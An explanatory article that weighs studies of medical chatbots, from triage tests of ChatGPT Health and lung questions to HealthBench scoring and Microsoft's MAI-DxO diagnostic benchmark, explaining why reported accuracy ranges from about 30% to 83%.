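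How hard doctors find a question only moderately predicts whether a model will get it wrong. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found a correlation of 0.40 between how often human candidates and models got each question right. If Kılınç chose questions that doctors find difficult, some may have been easy for the models, and vice versa.

Scores also vary by subject and task. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 30 studies, found scores from 21% to 93% on questions from treatment guidelines. A single score such as 70% could therefore come from studies of many different subjects and tasks.

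### Turkish and English

The İzmir questions may have been in Turkish, and a model trained mostly on English text could answer worse in Turkish. A 2024 review, *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*, lists as a limitation of language models that they may perform better in one language than in another. The review predates the current models by two years and doesn't establish how large the difference is for Turkish.

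High exam scores from Spain and Türkiye make it unlikely that chatbots do far worse in languages other than English. Language may still make some difference, because writing clear advice is much harder than picking an option from a list. A good answer for a patient in İzmir also needs local details, such as the emergency number (112) and the names medicines are sold under in Turkish pharmacies.

Measuring the effect of language would require asking the same questions in both languages and having the same graders score the answers. Draelos and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used one wording for each question, so their results can't separate the effect of language from other factors. Knowing which answers were in Turkish could also bias the graders, so a translator would first have to put all the answers into one language, and a poor translation could spoil a good answer. Until someone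 publishes such a comparison for the İzmir questions, language remains a possible reason for the low score, and the size of its effect is unknown.

### Old models, free versions and hostile questions

The main results are below, with the newest models first:

| Study | Models | Questions | Counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | three, July 2026 | lung questions, one third emergencies | not clinically acceptable | 12% to 26% |
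| BMJ Group (BMJ Open audit) | five, February 2025 | prompts that strain towards misinformation | somewhat or highly problematic | 50% |
| Draelos and colleagues | four, late 2024 | search-engine suggestions | below a specialist's written answer | 22% to 43% |
| | | | unsafe | 5% to 13.5% |
| Mingole and colleagues | four, autumn 2024 | participants' own prompts | validity below "average" | 24% |
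| University of Waterloo | ChatGPT-4o | exam questions without options | not correct | 63% |
| İzmir test | five, unknown | ten, unknown | not "correct and effective" | 70% |

The newest models have the lowest rate of poor answers, but the table can't prove that newer models are better, because the questions and standards also changed. Testing that requires putting the same questions to several generations of models. In the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 with clinicians, GPT-3.5 got 59.0% of the internal medicine questions right, GPT-4 Turbo 80.2%, GPT-4o 86.9% and o1 93.6%. Clinicians who had answered the same questions on the medical website Medscape averaged 83.3%. The share of wrong answers fell from 41% with GPT-3.5 to 6% with o1, which is now an old model itself.

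Newer versions have since replaced or overtaken every model in the studies from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI and Google have also released successors to the models that Xiao and colleagues tested in July 2026. This supports a common objection that graded tests exaggerate the danger because they measure old or free versions, often with questions written to make them fail. The BMJ Open researchers accept part of this objection, acknowledging that AI products change quickly and that their own hostile prompts may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

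Defenders of the tests reply that many people use the free versions and ask leading questions. They have a good case about the free versions. Draelos and colleagues tested free chatbots, and GPT-4o, which had the most users, had the highest share of unsafe answers. People who can choose a model don't always pick the best one. In the Penn State competition, only 26 of the 212 answers came from ChatGPT-4o, which had the highest ratings of the four models.

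The reply is less convincing for old versions. A person who opens a chatbot's website gets whatever model the company runs that day, and Meta switched from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 while Draelos and colleagues were still collecting answers. Few patients still ask 2024 models about their symptoms, so a failure rate from that year is a poor estimate of today's risk, even if the free version of a chatbot remains weaker than the paid one.

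Leading questions are common enough to appear among search suggestions. One of the nine questions on which all four chatbots failed was "How do you stop bowel incontinence naturally?", which assumes that a natural remedy is enough. Another question in the set asked how to treat "pregnancy sciatica". GPT-4o accepted the user's diagnosis and didn't mention that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of early labour. Nobody wrote these questions to trap a chatbot. They are milder than the ones in the BMJ Open audit, though, so the audit's 50% can't be read as the failure rate for ordinary patients.

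The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. Draelos and colleagues wrote every question with correct grammar and punctuation, although they note that models give worse answers to misspelled questions. Xiao and colleagues told each model that it was answering a patient and asked for clear and concise language, which a worried person is unlikely to do. They also switched off memory and personal settings where they could and stopped after the first reply, so a chatbot that asked a sensible question back could not use the answer.

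## Do chatbots recognise emergencies?

Kılınç's most serious warning was that a chatbot may tell someone who needs urgent care to wait. In the best-known test of this, a chatbot sent every patient with a textbook emergency, such as a stroke, to hospital, but told most patients with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within a day or two. The test's most quoted figure for such mistakes is 52%, but their true rate is much less certain than that makes it seem.

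### How a triage experiment works

Doctors write vignettes and agree on how urgent each one is, usually on a scale from staying at home to going to hospital at once. They may write several versions of a vignette that differ in one detail, such as the patient's sex or a friend's remark that it's nothing serious, to see whether that detail changes the advice. The model answers each version in a new conversation. Over-triage is advice that is more urgent than the case needs, and under-triage is the opposite.

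Researchers count the two errors separately because an overall score can hide missed emergencies. Here are invented results for a model that answers 100 vignettes:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Right | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to hospital now | 10 | 4 | 6 | not possible |
| see a doctor within days | 40 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| stay at home | 50 | 46 | not possible | 4 |
| all | 100 | 87 | 7 | 6 |

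The model is right 87% of the time and under-triages only 7% of the vignettes, yet it misses six of the ten emergencies.

Scores also depend on the mix of vignettes. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models gave the right advice 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes required immediate hospital care. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without missing an emergency.

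Some teams build their vignettes from hospital records instead of inventing patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) uses such vignettes and acknowledges that a doctor's notes may include conclusions reached after examining the patient. In that case, the model gets a tidier account than a frightened person would type.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had tested it with 960 prompts. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February.

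The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, a remark from friends or family, and obstacles such as a lack of transport. Three doctors set the right level of urgency independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

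| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

The 52% figure represents 33 misses in 64 answers, all about variants of two patients. One has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Sixteen near-copies of a vignette add little information about other emergencies, so the figure, like a score from ten questions, is based on a small number of cases.

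The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the oxygen level is slightly low, the patient can blow out air at only 62% of their best rate, and carbon dioxide is starting to build up in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard this combination as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot repeatedly found reassurance in the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, and in 15 of 16 when the prompt left out the measurements. (The supplement describes partial relief from the inhaler, while the main paper describes none, a difference that could affect a doctor's view of the urgency.)

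The team also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 answers. Including these cases in the main set would have made the headline miss rate 17% (33 of 192) instead of 52%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies among real users, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

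Remarks from friends or family had a smaller effect than the paper's abstract implies. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13% of answers with such a remark and 3% of answers without one. Only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 answers that shifted with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

The chatbot's handling of suicidal thoughts was inconsistent. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes on the subject. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained no laboratory results and in none when the prompt included normal results, although blood tests have no bearing on whether that person needs a crisis line.

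A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. They under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI objected that people don't use it this way. A spokesperson quoted by Advisory Board (2026) said ChatGPT Health was designed for follow-up questions that add context.

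Researchers in Australia tested this objection on other models. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, began with 17 scenarios of their own. When GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models had to pick a lettered option for an asthma case, they chose the emergency department in only 10 of 75 answers. When the same models answered the same case in their own words, they recommended emergency care all 75 times. Two Claude models were right in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

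The team then ran a stricter test with the original 60 vignettes and six models, and the result no longer supported that conclusion. Across all the vignettes the format made little difference, but on the four emergency vignettes free text looked worse:

| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | one letter | 82% | 17% |
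| original | free text | 81% | 35% |
| rewritten as a patient might put it | free text | 79% | 50% |
| rewritten as a patient might put it | one letter | 84% | 21% |

Much of the 50% comes from the scale. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, and they scored every miss as C. The answers typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or emergency department. But the scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so same-day advice counted as a missed emergency. The answers told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check their glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check.

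The format is only part of the explanation. When the prompt gave only the asthma patient's symptoms, the six models recommended the emergency department in only 7 of 42 answers across the four formats. Either current models all tend to underestimate this kind of attack, or the vignette doesn't describe a clear emergency.

Doctors disagree about whether the asthma case needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite American and British asthma guidelines and write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. The doctor who checked the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer, and rated the sampled same-day advice as safe. That doctor is also an author of the re-test, and the sample was small. Still, 28 of the 33 original misses depend on classing the asthma case as an emergency. Without that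 case, the miss rate is 5 of 32, or 16%, for a single patient with ketoacidosis.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues now make a narrower claim, that the measured error rate depends on the format. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. It ran on GPT-5-mini, while the re-test used other models, several of them more powerful. So it is still unknown whether ChatGPT Health would have given the asthma patient better advice in an ordinary conversation.

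### Would follow-up questions help?

OpenAI's defence assumes that a chatbot asks for missing information and then uses it. In the re-test, 37% of the free-text answers contained a direct question, and 60% made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this skill by revealing a patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the model had to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. When the right step was to ask, 11 models asked in only 33.5% of their answers, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. They often recommended care too early instead.

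The researchers illustrate a related problem with a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down and sipping water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asked its questions only at the end. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would probably consider this a defensible first reply because it covers the dangerous possibilities. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person can't easily tell from it what to do next. Both points seem fair, and a better answer would start with one or two questions. A weakness of CARE-Bench is that GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the answers, and human reviewers checked only part of its work.

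Even when models get more information, they may not use it well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave models a nurse-patient conversation in five stages. The models' triage was no better after the last stage than after the patient's opening complaint.

### Breathlessness and chest pain

The evidence closest to Kılınç's field comes from Xiao and colleagues. Of their 150 lung questions, 50 called for immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The models answered in free text, and the scale had a separate level for same-day care. In 14 of the 23 misses, the model recommended a same-day assessment. In the other nine, which were more serious, it advised waiting longer or staying at home.

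These rates may be too low, because the published counts are inconsistent. The models gave acceptable advice on 42, 36 and 31 of the 50 emergencies. Since over-triage is impossible at the highest level of urgency, every other answer must be under-triage or no clear recommendation. But the models gave no clear recommendation only two, three and six times in the whole test. If the counts of acceptable answers are right, the models under-triaged at least 12%, 22% and 26% of the emergencies.

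By either count, a person with a lung emergency faces a real risk of bad advice, and how large that risk is depends on the chatbot. When the team asked all 150 questions again, the advice changed drastically, for example from emergency care to home or routine care, on eight questions for Grok and two for ChatGPT.

The results for chest pain are better, though they come from very few cases. ChatGPT Health recognised the torn aorta, which causes sudden tearing pain, in all 32 answers. It also never underestimated the urgency of the clear-cut heart cases, which included new chest pain on exertion.

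Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, is harder to assess. None of the ChatGPT Health scenarios describes one, although one patient has a swollen calf after a long flight, which suggests a leg clot that could travel to the lungs. Xiao and colleagues class advice that could delay treatment for an embolism as a major safety error, but they report results by broad category and give no separate rate for embolism.

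### Children's eyes and attention problems

A study of questions from parents, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, found much higher scores and a similar clustering of errors. Yesil (2026), who summarises the study in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, refers to "pediatric symptoms", but the study covered only vision problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots respond when a child is struggling to breathe.

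The researchers screened ten families of models with 200 questions and kept the best four: versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-v4. Two clinicians then graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. The models chose the right course in 477 of 480 answers to standard questions and in 339 of 360 answers to more complex scenarios.

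The clinicians found safety failures in 8 of the 480 standard answers and 13 of the 360 complex ones. Nine of those 13 came from the 120 prompts that the researchers designed to invite risky advice, a failure rate of 7.5%. The rate on the other 240 complex prompts was under 2%.

The failures came from only two groups of standard questions and two complex scenarios. Yesil warns that a model with a very high average can still endorse a dangerous change of treatment when a parent words the question in a particular way. A parent who asks one of those questions faces a much higher risk than the average implies, though most others face almost none. The study has too few problem questions to show which of the four models is safest, and it shows nothing about the six model families that failed the screening.

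### Sending too many people to hospital

A chatbot could avoid under-triage entirely by sending everyone to hospital. Suppose 1,000 people ask about symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that catches all 20 but also sends 10% of the others to hospital causes 98 unnecessary visits, almost five for every real emergency. Missing an emergency is worse than sending one person to hospital unnecessarily, but unnecessary visits can also harm other patients. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes.

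ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients who could have stayed at home to the emergency department. When it over-triaged them, it mostly recommended an unneeded appointment. One example is the patient in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* who had had a sore throat for three days. The chatbot recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when the prompt gave only the symptoms, but in none when it also included a negative test for strep, a bacterial throat infection. Few people have such a result at home. The over-triage was more serious for patients who needed a doctor within a day or two, whom the chatbot sent to the emergency department in 35 of 160 answers.

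Older automated tools also make both kinds of error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. No study in the review reported serious harm attributable to the tool. These rates include patients at every level of urgency, so they aren't comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%. Its 9% under-triage rate across all clear-cut vignettes is a closer comparison.

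Few studies compare chatbots with doctors, and most are old. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, from 2024, tested models that companies have since replaced. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji judges that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage.

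For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot at night is a telephone advice line. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, which draws on Germany's 116117 on-call service, points out that trained staff can ask follow-up questions and check whether the answers make sense. They may also hear that a caller is too breathless to finish a sentence, which a typed message can't convey. But neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested their cases on an advice line, so their studies can't show whether its staff would have missed fewer emergencies.

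## Large benchmarks and diagnostic cases

Three weeks before the İzmir story appeared, Microsoft announced that its system had correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult medical cases, more than twice the share that doctors managed. That is far higher than the three out of ten in İzmir, but Microsoft's system had to name a disease and could order any test, while the models in İzmir presumably had to advise a member of the public. Large benchmarks also define success differently, and on one of the best known, some models have received marks as low as Kılınç's.

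### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models reply to health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes a public set of 5,000 conversations, with criteria that doctors wrote for grading the replies. The scoring works like this:

1. The model reads a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and writes the next reply.
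2. Each conversation has its own rubric. A criterion carries positive points if a good reply should meet it, and negative points if it describes something harmful or unhelpful.
3. A second language model, the grader, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it.
4. The points for all the criteria met, divided by the highest total available, give the score for that conversation.
5. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

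$$\text{score for one conversation} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a woman writes that she has been taking ibuprofen for back pain for three weeks, that her stools have turned black, and that she wonders whether to change her diet. Here is an invented rubric with two invented replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
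| tells her to see a doctor today | +10 | no | yes |
| explains that black stools can mean bleeding in the gut | +8 | yes | yes |
| tells her to stop taking ibuprofen | +7 | yes | no |
| asks about iron tablets, which also turn stools black | +5 | yes | no |
| suggests waiting a week to see if it clears up | −9 | no | no |
| **Score** | | 20/30 = 67% | 18/30 = 60% |

Reply A gets the higher score, but many doctors would prefer reply B, because only B sends her to someone who can find out whether she is bleeding. Doctors who had to decide whether each reply was "correct and effective" might well pass B and fail A. If reply A had also suggested waiting a week, its score would have dropped only to 37% (11/30), even though that advice could be dangerous.

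The scoring also favours long replies, since each extra sentence may meet another criterion. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, reports OpenAI's claim about its 2025 models, but a doctor who writes three lines could lose many points under such a rubric even if those lines cover everything the patient needs to do.

### HealthBench scores so far

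OpenAI has also released two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard contains challenging conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two doctors have validated. These are scores that OpenAI published in 2025 for models it has since replaced:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

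o3's score could therefore have been reported in headlines as 93% or 32%. GPT-4o scored exactly zero on the hard version, probably because of the floor, which would mean that its negative points at least cancelled out its positive ones.

A model can also score lower on a large benchmark than with a panel of doctors. GPT-4o got 32% on HealthBench, yet the doctors in the study by Draelos and colleagues found 68.5% of its answers to search-engine questions acceptable. A doctor can accept an answer that meets only a third of a long list of criteria.

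An average can hide a few terrible replies, so HealthBench also scores a model's least helpful reply. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported large improvements on this measure for its 2025 models and acknowledged that work remained.

The newest published score comes from a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests work that clinicians do. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, it covers care consultations, writing and documentation, and searches of the medical literature. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, ranks three models on it. As of 9 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 60.5 points, and the lowest of the three has 55.7. These scores are adjusted for length, which should reduce the advantage of long replies.

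The difference between 60.5 and o3's 59.8 doesn't show how much models improved in a year, because the conversations, the rubrics and the scoring all changed. OpenAI has also released stronger models since the July score, and it still tests them on HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from late October, both have sections on the benchmark. Scores are also difficult to compare between companies. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards.

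### Microsoft's 304 cases

The paper behind the October news, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, describes the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, sets out the method in detail.

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes puzzling hospital cases with their solutions. Nori and colleagues turned 304 of them, from 2017 to 2025, into an interactive test called SDBench. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

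A language model with access to the whole case file acts as gatekeeper and discloses only what each question or test would have shown. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available", which revealed that the player was on the wrong track. Every test has a price from an American health system's list, and a round of questions counts as a $300 visit, so ordering everything is expensive.

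In MAI-DxO, one language model takes five roles. The first ranks the three most likely diseases and updates the ranking after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

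DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the Science paper. A patient had weak legs, kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests, and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

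EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives the current figures, which include a second, more ordinary set of cases from emergency departments:

| Cases | Doctors' resources | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | none | 22% | 83% |
| 304 complex cases | textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| emergency department cases | not reported | 47% | 80% |

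News reports drew different multiples from these numbers. Habertürk's *Yapay zeka tıbbi teşhiste 2,3 kat başarılı* (2026), an Anadolu news agency story, used the comparison with doctors who had references in its headline (2.3 times). *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a South Korean report, led with the comparison with doctors without references (3.7 times). The 2025 version of the paper had claimed a factor of four. Habertürk's comparison is fairer, since doctors can normally look things up.

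In 2025, Nori and colleagues barred their 21 doctors from using search engines, chatbots and other outside sources because the published cases and their solutions are easy to find online. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best reached 41%.

All 21 doctors were generalists. The technology site TechCrunch, as cited by 박, objected that specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues raise the same question and acknowledge that no single doctor could master the full range of cases. The results therefore show that the system beats one generalist working alone, but not how it would do against a hospital team. On the more ordinary emergency cases, its lead shrank to 1.7 times.

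The underlying language model accounted for most of the five-role panel's diagnostic accuracy. In the 2025 tests, o3 with a simple prompt solved 78.6% of the cases. The panel raised this to 81.9%, a gain too small to be statistically significant, and cut the average cost of diagnostic tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

This suggests that an ordinary language model can diagnose very well if it gets the information it asks for. Someone using a chatbot at home can answer its questions, but can't provide test results such as a vitamin C level when it asks for them.

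### Exam questions and real patients

Other benchmarks have produced much worse results. In September 2026, Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* summarised a study in which the best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely 60% on open-ended ones. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Its preprint, *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), covers orthopaedics and sports medicine.

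According to Yesil Science, the researchers used 1,245 real patient cases. In fact there were 1,245 questions, and the preprint shows where they came from:

| Task | Source | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| recall a fact | official exams | 129, multiple choice |
| choose a diagnosis or treatment from a short note | official exams | 101, multiple choice |
| choose a diagnosis from an X-ray, CT or MRI scan | 203 patients | 203, multiple choice |
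| write a diagnosis, a treatment plan and the reasons for each | the same 203 patients | 812, open-ended |

The drop from 90% to 60% therefore reflects several changes besides the use of real patients. The model no longer has answer options to choose from, and it has to combine a scan with a patient's history and propose a treatment, on which good surgeons may differ.

The models seem to have been particularly weak at reading images. Wang and colleagues deliberately paired some histories with the wrong scan, such as a knee injury with an MRI of a shoulder. In a typical failure, the model relied on the text, ignored the scan and reported a torn knee ligament. This is alarming for a hospital that wants AI to read scans, but less relevant to someone who types a question about a cough.

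The 17 models in the preprint are also old, and many are small. The best-known, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations behind the current ones. Models with extra medical training did no better overall than general ones. The journal version adds three more models that can read images.

BRIDGE, a newer benchmark from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggests that images aren't the whole explanation. It tests how well models understand real clinical text, including health records and consultations between patients and doctors. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported in June that top models could score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and repetition, which exam writers leave out. Understanding a hospital record is a different skill from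 advising a patient, so the 44.8% doesn't estimate how often chatbots give good advice.

### Developers as examiners, models as graders

OpenAI designed HealthBench and publishes its own models' scores on it. Microsoft built both SDBench and the system that does well on it. Critics can fairly object that a developer may report whichever results look best, or tune a model to a test whose criteria it knows.

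Developers have responded mainly by opening their tests to others. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against doctors' criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations", and he praised OpenAI for releasing the conversations and criteria. Microsoft plans to share SDBench's evaluation code and cost calculations with researchers, according to 박. Outsiders can use these materials to check published scores, but the developer still chose what earns points, including, in HealthBench, how much more a thorough reply earns than a short one.

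Tests by outsiders are better evidence than developers' own tests. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on diagnosis and treatment decisions. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

A language model used as a grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. In the 2025 version of SDBench, o3 judged the diagnoses, and the best-performing setup of MAI-DxO also ran on o3. Nori and colleagues had doctors independently grade 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans. The doctors disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict. The doctors worked for Microsoft, but nothing in this check suggests that lenient grading produced the high scores.

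Judging whether a diagnosis such as "scurvy" matches the correct answer is easier than judging whether a reply gives a frightened person the right sense of urgency, so the good result for o3 is weak evidence about the reliability of HealthBench's grader. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade open-ended answers and had two senior surgeons grade a sample of 120. The surgeons agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.95), which shows that people can grade these answers consistently but is no evidence that GPT-4o graded them as the surgeons would have.

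### Cases the model may have seen before

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a test question and its answer. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score partly measures memorization of the answers.

The New England Journal of Medicine keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have trained on them anyway. They set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, and didn't run MAI-DxO on them until they had finished designing it. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, which is good evidence that memorization didn't produce the 2025 result.

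This protection is temporary, however. The training data for a 2026 model could include all 304 cases and articles about the benchmark, so each new generation needs to be tested on newer cases. HealthBench has the same problem because its conversations and criteria have been public since 2025.

Wang and colleagues avoided contamination in their patient cases by collecting them directly from eight hospitals, but their exam questions came from official question banks that the models could have seen. Some of the gap between 90% and 60% may therefore reflect familiarity with the exam questions rather than a weakness with patients.

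### Tidy cases and healthy patients

A published case is also easier to diagnose than a real patient. Its writer knows the diagnosis, leaves out most of what turned out to be irrelevant, and describes the rest in medical language. In SDBench, the gatekeeper answers in the same clear terms. A real patient may forget to mention a gastric bypass or be embarrassed to talk about drinking.

Defenders of the diagnostic results can cite the emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO still scored 80%. The Boston researchers also used actual cases from Beth Israel's emergency department and graded the model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital. At the first point, the little information available is mostly untidy. This largely answers the objection that models can solve only polished cases, but it doesn't fully answer it for chatbots, because emergency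 department staff had already questioned and examined these patients.

A more serious limitation is that none of the 304 cases involved a healthy patient. The illness was usually an unusual one, so a player that always suspected a rare disease wouldn't be penalized for it. Most people who ask a chatbot about tiredness or a headache have nothing serious, and a system that suggested scurvy or a tumour to all of them would do harm. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms and don't know whether the system's advantage extends to everyday complaints. A planned study at Beth Israel, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, should provide some evidence.

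### How 83% and three out of ten can both be accurate

GPT-4o is old, but so many researchers have tested it that its scores show how much depends on the test:

| Test of GPT-4o | Measure of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus (OpenAI) | share of points | 88.7% |
| internal medicine exam questions | right option | 86.9% |
| questions from search engines (Draelos and colleagues) | acceptable to a doctor | 68.5% |
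| the 304 journal cases (Nori and colleagues) | right diagnosis | 49.3% |
| exam questions without options (University of Waterloo) | correct answer | 37% |
| HealthBench (OpenAI) | share of points | 32.0% |
| questions about Kawasaki disease | completely correct answer | 18.2% |
| HealthBench Hard (OpenAI) | share of points | 0.0% |

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, which may explain a little of this spread, but most of it must come from the questions and the scoring. A reader would think GPT-4o was an excellent medical adviser or a useless one depending on whether they saw only the top two rows or only the bottom three.

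The same ten answers can get very different scores under different grading methods. Suppose three of them earn 95% of the points on a rubric and the other seven earn 45%. The average is 60%, about what the leading models have scored on HealthBench and its successor. If doctors pass only answers that earn at least 80%, three of the ten pass.

For a strong model to get 83% on one test and 30% on another, the second test would need a stricter standard, harder questions, less information or some combination of these. The İzmir test could have had all three. A typed question usually contains much less information than MAI-DxO could get by asking. Microsoft also let a strong model work through each case in several rounds, while a person testing five chatbots might accept the first reply.

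## What happens when patients and clinics use these systems

A chatbot that does well on test questions helps patients only if they give it the right facts and act sensibly on its reply. In a British trial published in February 2026, people who used chatbots identified the right illness about a third of the time, while the same models identified it in 95% of cases when researchers gave them the full description.

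### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford released a first version of the trial in 2025, before it appeared in Nature Medicine. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors drew up ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain to work out what the illness might be and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor.

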